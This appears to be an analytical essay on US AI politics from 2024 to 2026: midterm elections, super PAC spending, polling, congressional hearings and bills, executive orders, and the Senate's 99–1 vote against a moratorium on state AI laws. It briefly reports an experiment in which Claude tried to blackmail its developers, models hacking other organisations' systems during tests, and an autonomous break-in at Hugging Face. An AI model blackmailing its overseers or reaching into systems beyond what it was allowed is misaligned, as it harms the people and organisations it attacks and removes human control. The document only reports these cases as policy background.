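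Candidates' campaigns and voters' choices are better evidence that AI came to matter more to voters. Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after making data centres central to their campaigns. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) names House candidates in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who won in the same way. In South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Senator Darline Graham, whom she had called "Data Center Darline".

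Voters also approved limits on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). One of these, in Kansas, restricted a type of battery storage. Nothing comparable happened in 2024, when the presidential candidates hardly mentioned AI.

### Whether AI changed votes

Several people quoted after the election said that AI had decided races, but most of them had an interest in saying so. Alex Bores, a New York Democrat whom an industry super PAC had spent millions to defeat, told Politico that allying with the worst parts of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". The founder of a pro-regulation super PAC spoke of a "revolt against data centers".

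The exit polls suggest that AI had a smaller effect. CBS News' *exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) attributes the result mainly to the economy and to Trump. Most voters said his tariffs had hurt the economy, his immigration enforcement had gone too far, and his military action against Iran had been wrong. Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their own area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

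The survey that Talking Points Memo describes found a stronger connection. In August 2026 researchers asked 1,000 adults about data centres and their votes. Among opponents of data centres, 48 per cent intended to support the local Democrat for the House and 25 per cent the Republican. Opponents were more likely to favour Democrats even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

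That result could mean that data centres won votes for Democrats, or that people who had already decided to vote Democratic picked up their candidate's complaint about data centres. A single survey cannot show which came first. The researchers claimed only that Republicans' ties to the industry "may have contributed" to their losses.

Fortune's tally of the closest races suggests that party mattered more than AI policy. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* that most Republicans in those races lost, whether they were backed by super PACs that wanted light regulation or by those that wanted stronger safeguards. If voters had mainly been judging candidates on AI, the Republicans who favoured safeguards should have done better than the others. The comparison is rough, because few voters would have known which group had paid for an advertisement.

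### The super PACs

Two networks of super PACs accounted for most of the political spending on AI. Leading the Future, to which Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, wanted light federal regulation that would override state laws. Public First, which had significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. Each network had one arm to support Republicans and another to support Democrats.

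Leading the Future and Public First fought the year's most expensive AI contest in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Other politicians may have taken his defeat as a warning about the industry's money, but it is poor evidence that Democratic voters disliked safety rules. The contest also didn't reflect a gap between the parties, since it took place within one of them.

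The industry's network then became much more cautious. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after many of his employees objected. The group's only named Democratic donor, the investor Ron Conway, said he would not give again. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports, based on federal records, that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The main exception was the $4.8 million that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent on Graham in South Carolina in the final weeks.

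Published totals for this spending differ by more than a factor of two, mostly because they count different things. Besides Stan and Sledge, NDTV Profit gives totals for each network, and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a combined total for the cryptocurrency and AI industries.

| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together | White |
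| At least $117 million | $63 million that Public First reported for itself, plus $54 million by Leading the Future | NDTV Profit |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $50.7 million | Both AI networks, primaries only | Sledge |

White attributes $170 million of the $250 million to cryptocurrency, which leaves about $80 million for AI. This is close to Stan's $79 million but does not independently confirm it, because she took her figure from a tracker that White runs. The $117 million is harder to explain, but it probably includes spending outside House and Senate races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida. Public First also counted its own spending, and political groups do not always use the same definitions as outside trackers.

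The $79 million is the best figure for congressional races. If the totals are comparable, nearly two-thirds of it went to primaries and more than a quarter went to the Bores race, for which Sledge counted $21.3 million.

Technology billionaires put far larger sums into the same elections, but most of that spending was not about AI. Musk spent more than $445 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and less than half of that $116 million went to Leading the Future.

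The networks' success rates are not much of a guide to public opinion either. Leading the Future supported 48 candidates for Congress and 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. White describes cryptocurrency groups also supporting candidates in safe seats to improve their record. Their main network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

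Some winners did not support the policy their donors wanted. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation, and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's largest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Data centres, jobs and catastrophe

Voters who objected to AI in 2026 were not necessarily worried about catastrophic risk. The August survey asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed data centres. Twenty-eight per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life, including noise, and 10 per cent the cost of utilities. Another 13 per cent broadly distrusted AI or its industry. One of them wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to what safety advocates ask for. But most of the reasons people gave would apply equally to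 any large factory.

In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from the autumn, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Majorities in both parties saw these risks as high. Only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction; 40 per cent of Democrats did, compared with 24 per cent of Republicans. The party gap was almost twice as wide on economic inequality, where 66 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk.

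A third of the country believes that AI carries a high risk of killing everyone, yet in July 2026 fewer than one person in 200 told Gallup that technology was the country's most important problem. Most people who accept that extinction is a serious possibility apparently do not treat it as a political problem like inflation. They may think it is far off or that no politician can do much about it, or they may have agreed with the pollster without much thought.

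Republicans were more worried than voters overall in an earlier poll. In March 2026, Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reported that 58 per cent of Republicans were very or extremely concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52 per cent of all voters. The figure was 63 per cent among very conservative voters. Trump later called warnings about AI a "hoax", which may have made Republicans less worried by the autumn. However, being concerned about a loss of control is different from thinking extinction is likely, so the change in wording could explain the whole difference between the polls.

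### Whether conflict raises attention

In 2024 the parties' conflict over AI was mostly about a reporting rule for developers that few voters had heard of, so it could do little to raise or lower voters' attention to AI. By 2026 the issue was more tangible to people in many places, because companies wanted to build data centers near their homes.

Voters seem to have become concerned before the parties made much of the issue. In Annenberg's interviews, opposition to new local data centres had risen in both parties by the summer, even though the president strongly supported building them. He had told Americans who did not want one that they could live in "squalor". Many Republican candidates responded to their voters by distancing themselves from unrestricted construction. The rise among Republicans is hard to attribute to a party cue, since their party's leader was giving the opposite one.

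Neither party had an obvious advantage on AI at the start of the year. Newsmax reported that in an NBC News poll that ended on 3 March, 20 per cent of registered voters thought Republicans would handle AI better, 19 per cent chose Democrats, and 33 per cent said neither was doing a good job. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster whose firm helped to conduct the poll, called the issue "up for grabs". Politicians therefore had a reason to compete for it once they believed it could win votes. Democrats did so, and their advertisements and speeches probably brought AI to the attention of people who had no data centre nearby.

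Local disputes, fears about jobs and a series of cyberattacks had already made voters uneasy about AI by 2026, and partisan conflict then probably made them pay more attention to it. None of the evidence suggests that partisan conflict lowered attention in either the 2024 or the 2026 election. Something similar had happened with climate change, where the parties moved apart while Democrats came to care more about the issue.

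The extra attention went mainly to data centres and jobs, though a few candidates also raised larger dangers. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won re-election easily, spoke in his victory speech of technology titans building bunkers while warning that their own product could cause human extinction. This attention may help people who want protection from catastrophic AI risk, but a politician could satisfy many voters who opposed data centres just by keeping one out of their county.

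## Whether officials gave AI risk less attention

Party conflict over AI had little effect on voters' attention, but it could have changed what officials worked on, since officials deal with many subjects that voters ignore. Interest in AI risk never clearly fell in Congress after the 2024 campaign. The executive branch mostly stopped talking about AI safety in 2025, kept some of the work under other names, and returned to the subject in 2026 after AI systems became much better at hacking.

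### Local officials before the campaign

Local Republican officials were becoming more favourable to AI regulation before the campaign began. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls local officials, drew a separate random sample for each survey and got complete answers from 524 people in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

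| Officials who agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 points |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 points |
| All officials | 56% | 74% | +18 points |
| Party gap | 32 points | 16 points | −16 points |

The rise among all officials was statistically significant, but the difference between the parties' rises was not, so it is less certain that the gap halved. Hatz and colleagues corrected for testing many questions at once, which they acknowledge makes real differences easier to miss. They also surveyed different people each year, so they cannot show that any particular Republican changed their mind.

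A year before the Republican platform, Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI, but Republicans were already less favourable to most of the specific policies in the survey, including rules to make sure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Support for these policies did not change detectably between the two years of the survey.

Judging by its published results, CivicPulse has not repeated the questions since the campaign, so it is unclear whether Republican support lasted. Local officials' views are also an imperfect guide to those of federal policymakers. Most local officials thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half felt too poorly informed to make them.

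State legislators did pass more AI laws, with 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), and a record number in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Hatz and colleagues cite a count of only 14 for 2023, so the totals depend on what counts as an AI law. Most of these laws had little to do with catastrophic AI risk, but they show that the campaign did not deter state officials from regulating AI.

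### Hearings and bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced 88 AI bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023, when they also held at least 28 hearings on AI. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, analysed the hearings with an AI model that sorts text by topic. Its *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) found that members began the year discussing a new federal agency and ended it discussing rules for particular industries and harms. The group represents companies that would probably prefer no new agency, but the finding fits the Senate's own record. If the finding is right, Congress was losing interest in licensing AI before the Republican Party had taken a position on it.

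Some senators kept returning to the larger dangers of AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) lists the topics of the Senate Judiciary Committee's AI oversight hearings in 2023 and 2024, which included journalism, election deepfakes, general principles for regulation and "Insiders' Perspectives". At the last of these, in September 2024, Blumenthal and Hawley questioned people who had worked at or helped to govern leading AI companies. Hawley still took part two months after the Republican platform was released. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), published that July, also found that many American policymakers recognised extreme risks from misuse and loss of control.

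The AI Safety Institute, the government's main AI safety body, had no basis in statute, so a new administration could rename or close it. In July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bipartisan bill to establish the institute in law, and the House Science Committee approved a similar bill in September. Neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Partisanship may have contributed, since Cruz was attacking the institute's work at the time, but most bills that leave committee never become law. The committee approvals, which suggest that the two parties still agreed about testing, are better evidence of their views than the bills' later failure.

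After the Republicans took control of both chambers in January 2025, hearings on AI remained frequent. Stanford HAI counted 102 witnesses on AI in congressional hearings that year, compared with 5 in 2017. The share from industry rose from 13 to 37 per cent between those years, and academics made up 15 per cent in 2025. These figures measure attention to AI in general, and industry witnesses do not necessarily play down its risks. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025), committees held four hearings on AI in one week of September 2025. At one of them, Republican witnesses argued that Congress should override state AI laws to protect innovation. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* reports that members of both parties also worked to address sexual deepfakes and chatbots that harm children, and that the Senate passed a bill to let victims of these deepfakes sue.

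The clearest discussion of catastrophe in 2025 took place on 25 June, in the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Mark Beall, a witness, told members that the United States was in two races. He described one as a familiar contest with China for commercial and military advantage, and the other, a race towards superintelligence, as "humanity against time and our own creation" (Beall, 2025). Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix*, in which people fight an army of machines (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). He said China was trying to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed human abilities and act without human intervention.

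Republicans at the hearing took the danger just as seriously. Dusty Johnson of South Dakota said that anyone who felt no urgency was not paying attention. Neal Dunn of Florida raised an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail its developers, and Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked about AI that automates AI research. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said these questions would have been unthinkable a few months earlier, but noted that spring 2023 had felt similar. The Republican platform did not stop these members from discussing loss of control, and it probably helped that they could raise it while discussing how to beat China.

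Other meetings returned to more immediate problems. In April 2026, a House subcommittee invited members to share their worries about AI. Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) records a Democrat's alarm that federal workers might be giving chatbots sensitive data, and a Republican's question about pornographic deepfakes. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might stop American troops from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral.

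### The bills of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. On 10 August, House members wrote to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, asking for immediate open hearings with the companies' chief executives. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), describes advanced models as "a clear risk to the safety and security of the American people". Members of both parties were soon proposing laws, as LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, describes. In November the law firm Crowell & Moring surveyed what the next Congress might take up, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) covers these four measures:

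| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Require audits, safety assessments and incident reports; let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (Republican), Murphy (Democrat) | Make those who develop or operate AI agents liable for hacking |
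| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Bar the release of superintelligence; pause advanced AI development until a federal agency is in place |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat) | Require a way to shut systems down; let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |

In 2024, Lieu had doubted that Congress needed to crack down on AI. The FRONTIER Act, which had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by November, would let the government stop AI development, a power the Biden order never contained. A Republican co-wrote the bill, which suggests that the party's members had not come to regard all AI safety rules as left-wing.

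The strictest proposed restrictions came from the left. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version of the Sanders and Casar bill would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. People who recklessly broke some of its provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

John Kennedy, the Republican senator who had questioned Altman in 2023, announced his own kill-switch bill in September 2026. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported no timetable for a vote on his bill, Sanders's or Hawley's. That same day, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on theirs, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). By then, members had introduced dozens of AI bills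 in both chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Introducing a bill takes little effort, so the number of bills is a better sign of what interests individual members than of what their leaders consider urgent.

### What the executive branch dropped and kept

Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025 and signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", three days later. The new order made American dominance in AI the government's aim and required officials to review agency actions taken under Biden's order and undo any that conflicted with the new policy. The revocation had ended developers' federal duty to report their safety tests, and the new order did not replace it.

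Vice President Vance explained the change to other governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He repeated his earlier suspicion that large companies ask for safety rules because the rules benefit them. He also said that he was not dismissing all safety concerns, but this attracted less notice. The speech was a much stronger party cue than the platform's two sentences, because it showed officials who wanted to please the White House that they should avoid the word "safety".

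The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, which 60 countries had signed. Britain also declined, according to Stanford HAI, and in the same week its centre-left Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The French hosts had also replaced "safety" with "action" in the title of the summit series, which Britain had begun in 2023. The retreat from the word "safety" was therefore partly international, and American partisanship cannot fully explain it.

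In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre would still make voluntary testing agreements with companies and study demonstrable risks, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks or in biological and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign AI systems for hidden dangers and resist foreign rules that burdened American firms. Lutnick's announcement did not list loss of control among the risks.

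In its AI Action Plan, published the following month, the administration brought back some of what was missing. It called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and for government tests of whether the most advanced models threaten national security. In December, Congress passed an annual defence act with provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Trump's officials kept the work they could describe as national security, and dropped the reporting duty and most of the work on bias.

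### The dispute with Anthropic and the June order

The administration's quarrel with Anthropic in early 2026 was about who may set limits on military AI. After the company refused to remove its safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Defense Department declared it a supply-chain risk. The administration reasonably held that elected governments, not contractors, should decide how the armed forces fight. But officials were punishing a company for keeping safeguards, and other developers could conclude that doing the same might lose them government business. The dispute had little to do with whether AI might escape control, although McGuire's remark in April about scruples suggests how easily politicians could connect the two issues.

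Within months the same government wanted Anthropic and its rivals to let it examine their models. Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws on a scale that worried security officials, and the White House drafted an order on reviewing such models before release. Some officials compared the proposed reviews to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then called it off. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributes the cancellation to an overnight campaign by Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sacks, who reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on America's lead over China.

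He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June, this time in private. Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models* reports that the main concession was to cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30. The review works as follows:

1. Officials write classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
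2. A developer may ask the government whether a model qualifies, and the National Security Agency decides.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners.

Every step involving a company is voluntary, and nothing in the order may be read as creating a compulsory licence. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, saw a sharp change of direction. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) described the administration as still firmly in favour of innovation. Both descriptions are fair. Companies that cooperate give the government the model itself, whereas the Biden order required only information about it. But a company can refuse, and the tests cover only cyberattacks. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking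 would not be a covered frontier model.

### The September accord and binding rules

The summer's incidents led the White House to go a little further. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on what he had begun calling "super intelligence". The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to stop their tools from hacking or from getting into other systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The accord therefore covers AI that acts against its developers' wishes, which the June order largely left out. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". It is not legally binding, so the government cannot fine a company that ignores it.

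Also on 29 September, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications wherever the law allows, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. Researchers who measure attention by counting the words "AI safety" in federal documents will have to allow for this, because the count may fall steeply after September 2026 even if officials are doing more safety work than before.

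On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the force will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and other failures, and that it must recommend a federal role in overseeing AI within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. Its other leaders include Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Sacks also still advises the president, so the tech right still has a place in the White House.

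Trump continued to oppose binding rules. He said several times that warnings about AI were a "hoax", and when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings. He argued that slowing down could help Chinese companies and that law enforcement could deal with people who misuse AI, although the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face involved no human hacker who could be prosecuted.

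### Why attention fell and returned

The change of government explains only when Trump revoked Biden's order. Partisan coding better explains why he did not replace its reporting duty, even though the same officials went on testing models for the same weapons. Republicans had campaigned against the whole order as left-wing, so keeping part of it would have been awkward. Partisan coding also helps explain why the institute dropped "safety" from its name, though the British example suggests this might have happened anyway.

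The effects of lobbying are easier to date. The technology executives delayed the June order by 12 days and probably shortened the review by 60 days. They could not stop the order, even with Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg on the same side. Companies want to avoid rules whichever party holds the White House, so some of this pressure would have existed under Harris. Her officials might have been less willing to cancel a ceremony overnight in response.

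Rivalry with China was the reason officials gave most often, but it does not predict their decisions well. Trump cited China when he shelved the May draft, but Republicans on the House committee also cited it when they asked about loss of control. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By the following May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One would expect a government mainly concerned with staying ahead of China to care more about restricting chip sales than about avoiding a 30-day review. Supporters of the sales could answer that Chinese firms that buy American chips stay dependent on America, but many members of both parties were not persuaded.

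Officials turned their attention back to AI risk in 2026 mainly because the technology had advanced. Trump was still president and his party still controlled Congress, but models could now break into computers on their own. Republican officials' response to Mythos and the Hugging Face attack suggests that the issue's partisan associations had not fixed their view of the risk. Those associations seem to have had more effect on which remedies they would accept. The White House was willing to ask companies for their models and encourage them to hire auditors, but not to require either.

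Congress may soon show whether the parties can agree on a requirement. More than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November 2026, with Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked about automated AI research, as one of its three chairs. That month, Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than its own rules and to require audits when AI systems help build their successors. But Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers from January 2027 and could pass such a bill in the House without him, but they would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

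## The Senate vote against a moratorium on state AI laws

Members of Congress introduced dozens of AI bills in 2025 and 2026 but seldom had to vote on one. The clearest exception came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws by 99 to 1. Trump's advisers wanted the moratorium, but 52 of the 53 Republican senators voted against it, which suggests that Republicans did not see AI safety entirely as a Democratic cause. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of those senators had apparently been ready to accept a milder moratorium the day before.

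### How budget rules shaped the text

House Republicans added the moratorium in May 2025 to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of tax and spending cuts. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, with a few exceptions. The House passed the package on 22 May by 215 to 214. Two Republicans joined all the voting Democrats in opposing it.

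Republican leaders were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. The Byrd rule bars provisions from reconciliation bills if they do not affect federal spending or revenue, or affect them only incidentally. If a senator objects to such a provision, it stays in the bill only if 60 senators vote to keep it. The parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, advises the Senate on which provisions break the rule.

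A plain ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises money, so a single objection would probably have been enough to remove it. Cruz, who by then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote it to require states to stop regulating AI if they wanted money from the federal broadband programme. The parliamentarian allowed the provision after this change, according to Raw Story's *'Reject this': State lawmakers beg Congress to ditch key megabill provision*. Axios (2025) reported that Cruz revised the text further to win her approval. By the time of the vote, states that regulated AI would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

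The penalty had become far smaller. The whole broadband programme was worth $42.5 billion, or $850 million per state if divided equally, while the new fund came to $10 million per state. California could have given up $10 million and continued regulating the world's largest AI companies. On that reading of the text, the Senate rejected a much milder measure than the House ban.

Attaching the moratorium to broadband grants gave Republicans another reason to oppose it. Axios found that some objected because their states already had AI laws they valued, and some because the moratorium put the popular grants at risk. A senator with the second objection might not have cared about AI regulation.

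### Letters from the states

Forty attorneys general from both parties had written to congressional leaders in May to oppose the ban, arguing that it would undo reasonable state efforts against known harms. More than 260 state legislators sent their own letter, according to MeriTalk. Both groups stood to lose power under the ban regardless of how harmful AI was, because attorneys general enforce state laws and legislators write them.

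The letter from Sanders and 16 other Republican governors, dated 27 June, was more awkward for Republican leaders. The governors praised the budget package and Trump's aim of American dominance in AI, but asked Congress to remove the moratorium. They accused Congress of "burying" it "without a thoughtful public debate". They also raised the argument about competing with China, and replied that the country should not sacrifice people's health and safety to win.

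The governors called the provision a ten-year prohibition, which fitted the House text better than the Senate's condition on funding. But they wrote four days before the vote, when the provision still had a good chance of surviving, so their letter is better evidence of Republican opposition than the votes of senators who opposed the provision once it was clearly going to fail.

But it is poor evidence of attitudes toward catastrophic AI risk, because the governors' examples were Arkansas's rules on copyright, people's likenesses and sexually explicit AI images, and a Utah law that requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

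### The deal between Cruz and Blackburn

Over the last weekend of June, Cruz negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Under it, the moratorium would have lasted five years and made allowances for laws protecting children and for Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Cruz said Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

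Critics pointed out that states could still have trouble enforcing a favoured law if it put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. If Tennessee required every chatbot company to check its users' ages, for example, the law would count as child protection, but a company could argue that the checks were too burdensome. The state might then spend years in court before it knew whether it could enforce the law and keep its federal money.

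Blackburn withdrew on Monday 30 June. She told MeriTalk that the language could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that she wanted federal laws on children's safety and online privacy first. That night she and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, proposed an amendment to delete the whole provision, with the operative text "Strike section 40012".

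Cruz then withdrew the compromise, so senators voted only on removing the ten-year version, shortly after four in the morning. He suggested a voice vote, which would have left no record of how anyone voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one. According to a passage from The Hill reproduced in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, Cruz acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". This suggests that those senators were not firmly against the moratorium. Some of them may have wanted to avoid offending either their governors or the White House.

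### What else could produce 99 to 1

If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to delete the provision, the amendment needed only four Republican votes to pass, far fewer than it got. Once Blackburn and three other Republicans had decided to vote for it, the remaining 49 could not save the moratorium and gained little by defending it. The 99 to 1 tally could therefore reflect either nearly united Republican opposition to the moratorium or a few real opponents and many senators who joined the winning side.

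The larger bill gave Republicans another reason to drop the moratorium. Inside Privacy reports that the Senate passed the bill later that day by 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie, and that the House passed it again by 218 to 214. One more Republican vote against the bill in the Senate would have defeated it, and conservatives in both chambers had complained about the moratorium. Even a senator who liked the moratorium might have given it up to save the tax cuts.

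States' rights also gave Republicans a respectable reason to oppose the moratorium. In a speech opening the previous day's debate, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), the Republican leader John Thune praised moving power out of Washington and "back to State and local governments". He was defending tax cuts, but Blackburn could have made the same argument against Cruz on the moratorium.

Persuasive advocates for child safety included Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide. She wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Musicians mattered especially to Blackburn because the country music industry is based in Nashville. On the Senate floor she praised the states for protecting children and entertainers, while Congress had failed to pass laws on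 online privacy and deepfakes.

The terms of the failed deal suggest which of these concerns Cruz thought would win votes. He offered to exempt laws protecting children and artists' voices, but none of the reported exemptions covered laws on catastrophic AI risk. Few such laws existed at the time. California did not enact SB 53 until September, and New York's governor had not yet signed the RAISE Act. Striking the moratorium left room for both laws, but probably few of the Republicans who voted to strike it intended that.

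The vote rules out an extreme form of partisan coding, in which a Republican would have to oppose all AI regulation to remain in good standing. Republicans were able to stay united that night. When the Daily Caller News Foundation counted, the Senate had taken at least 45 votes in the session, and Blackburn's amendment was the only one that had passed. Her colleagues would not have joined her so readily if they had expected their supporters to see the vote as a betrayal.

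### Senators whose votes hid their views

Cruz, who wrote the Senate's moratorium, voted to remove it. Hawley, who proposed compulsory federal testing of advanced AI three months later, also voted to remove it. The final tally alone does not show that the two disagreed about AI more sharply than almost any other two Republicans in the Senate.

On Sunday, Blackburn was prepared to let Congress restrain state AI laws for five years, but by Tuesday she had led the defeat of the moratorium. She objected to preemption that left children and artists unprotected and was willing to consider it in exchange for federal protections, so her reversal did not mean she had become a supporter of AI safety rules. Cantwell, the amendment's other sponsor, also wanted a federal framework, one that "accelerates U.S. leadership" in AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium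 from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. He opposed Trump's larger bill and had just announced that he would not run again, which he said gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes". His vote was not an act of loyalty to Trump. It is only weak evidence that other Republicans would have voted with him if they had been retiring too.

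Several people thought the five-year version could have passed. Cruz, who as its sponsor was not a neutral judge, said it would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. But Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, also said that only hours before the vote it had looked as though it might survive. Andrews also reported momentum behind the deal in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. If they were right, a few changes of wording and one senator's decision made the difference between a narrow Republican victory and a 99–1 defeat.

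The percentages from the roll calls on the larger package and on Blackburn's amendment are misleading because neither vote measured how many Republicans wanted to stop states from regulating AI. In May, 99 per cent of House Republicans who voted yes or no supported the bill containing the ban, and no Democrats did, but that vote was mainly about taxes and spending. Less than six weeks later, after the bargaining had failed, 98 per cent of Republican senators and all the Democrats voted to remove the Senate's version.

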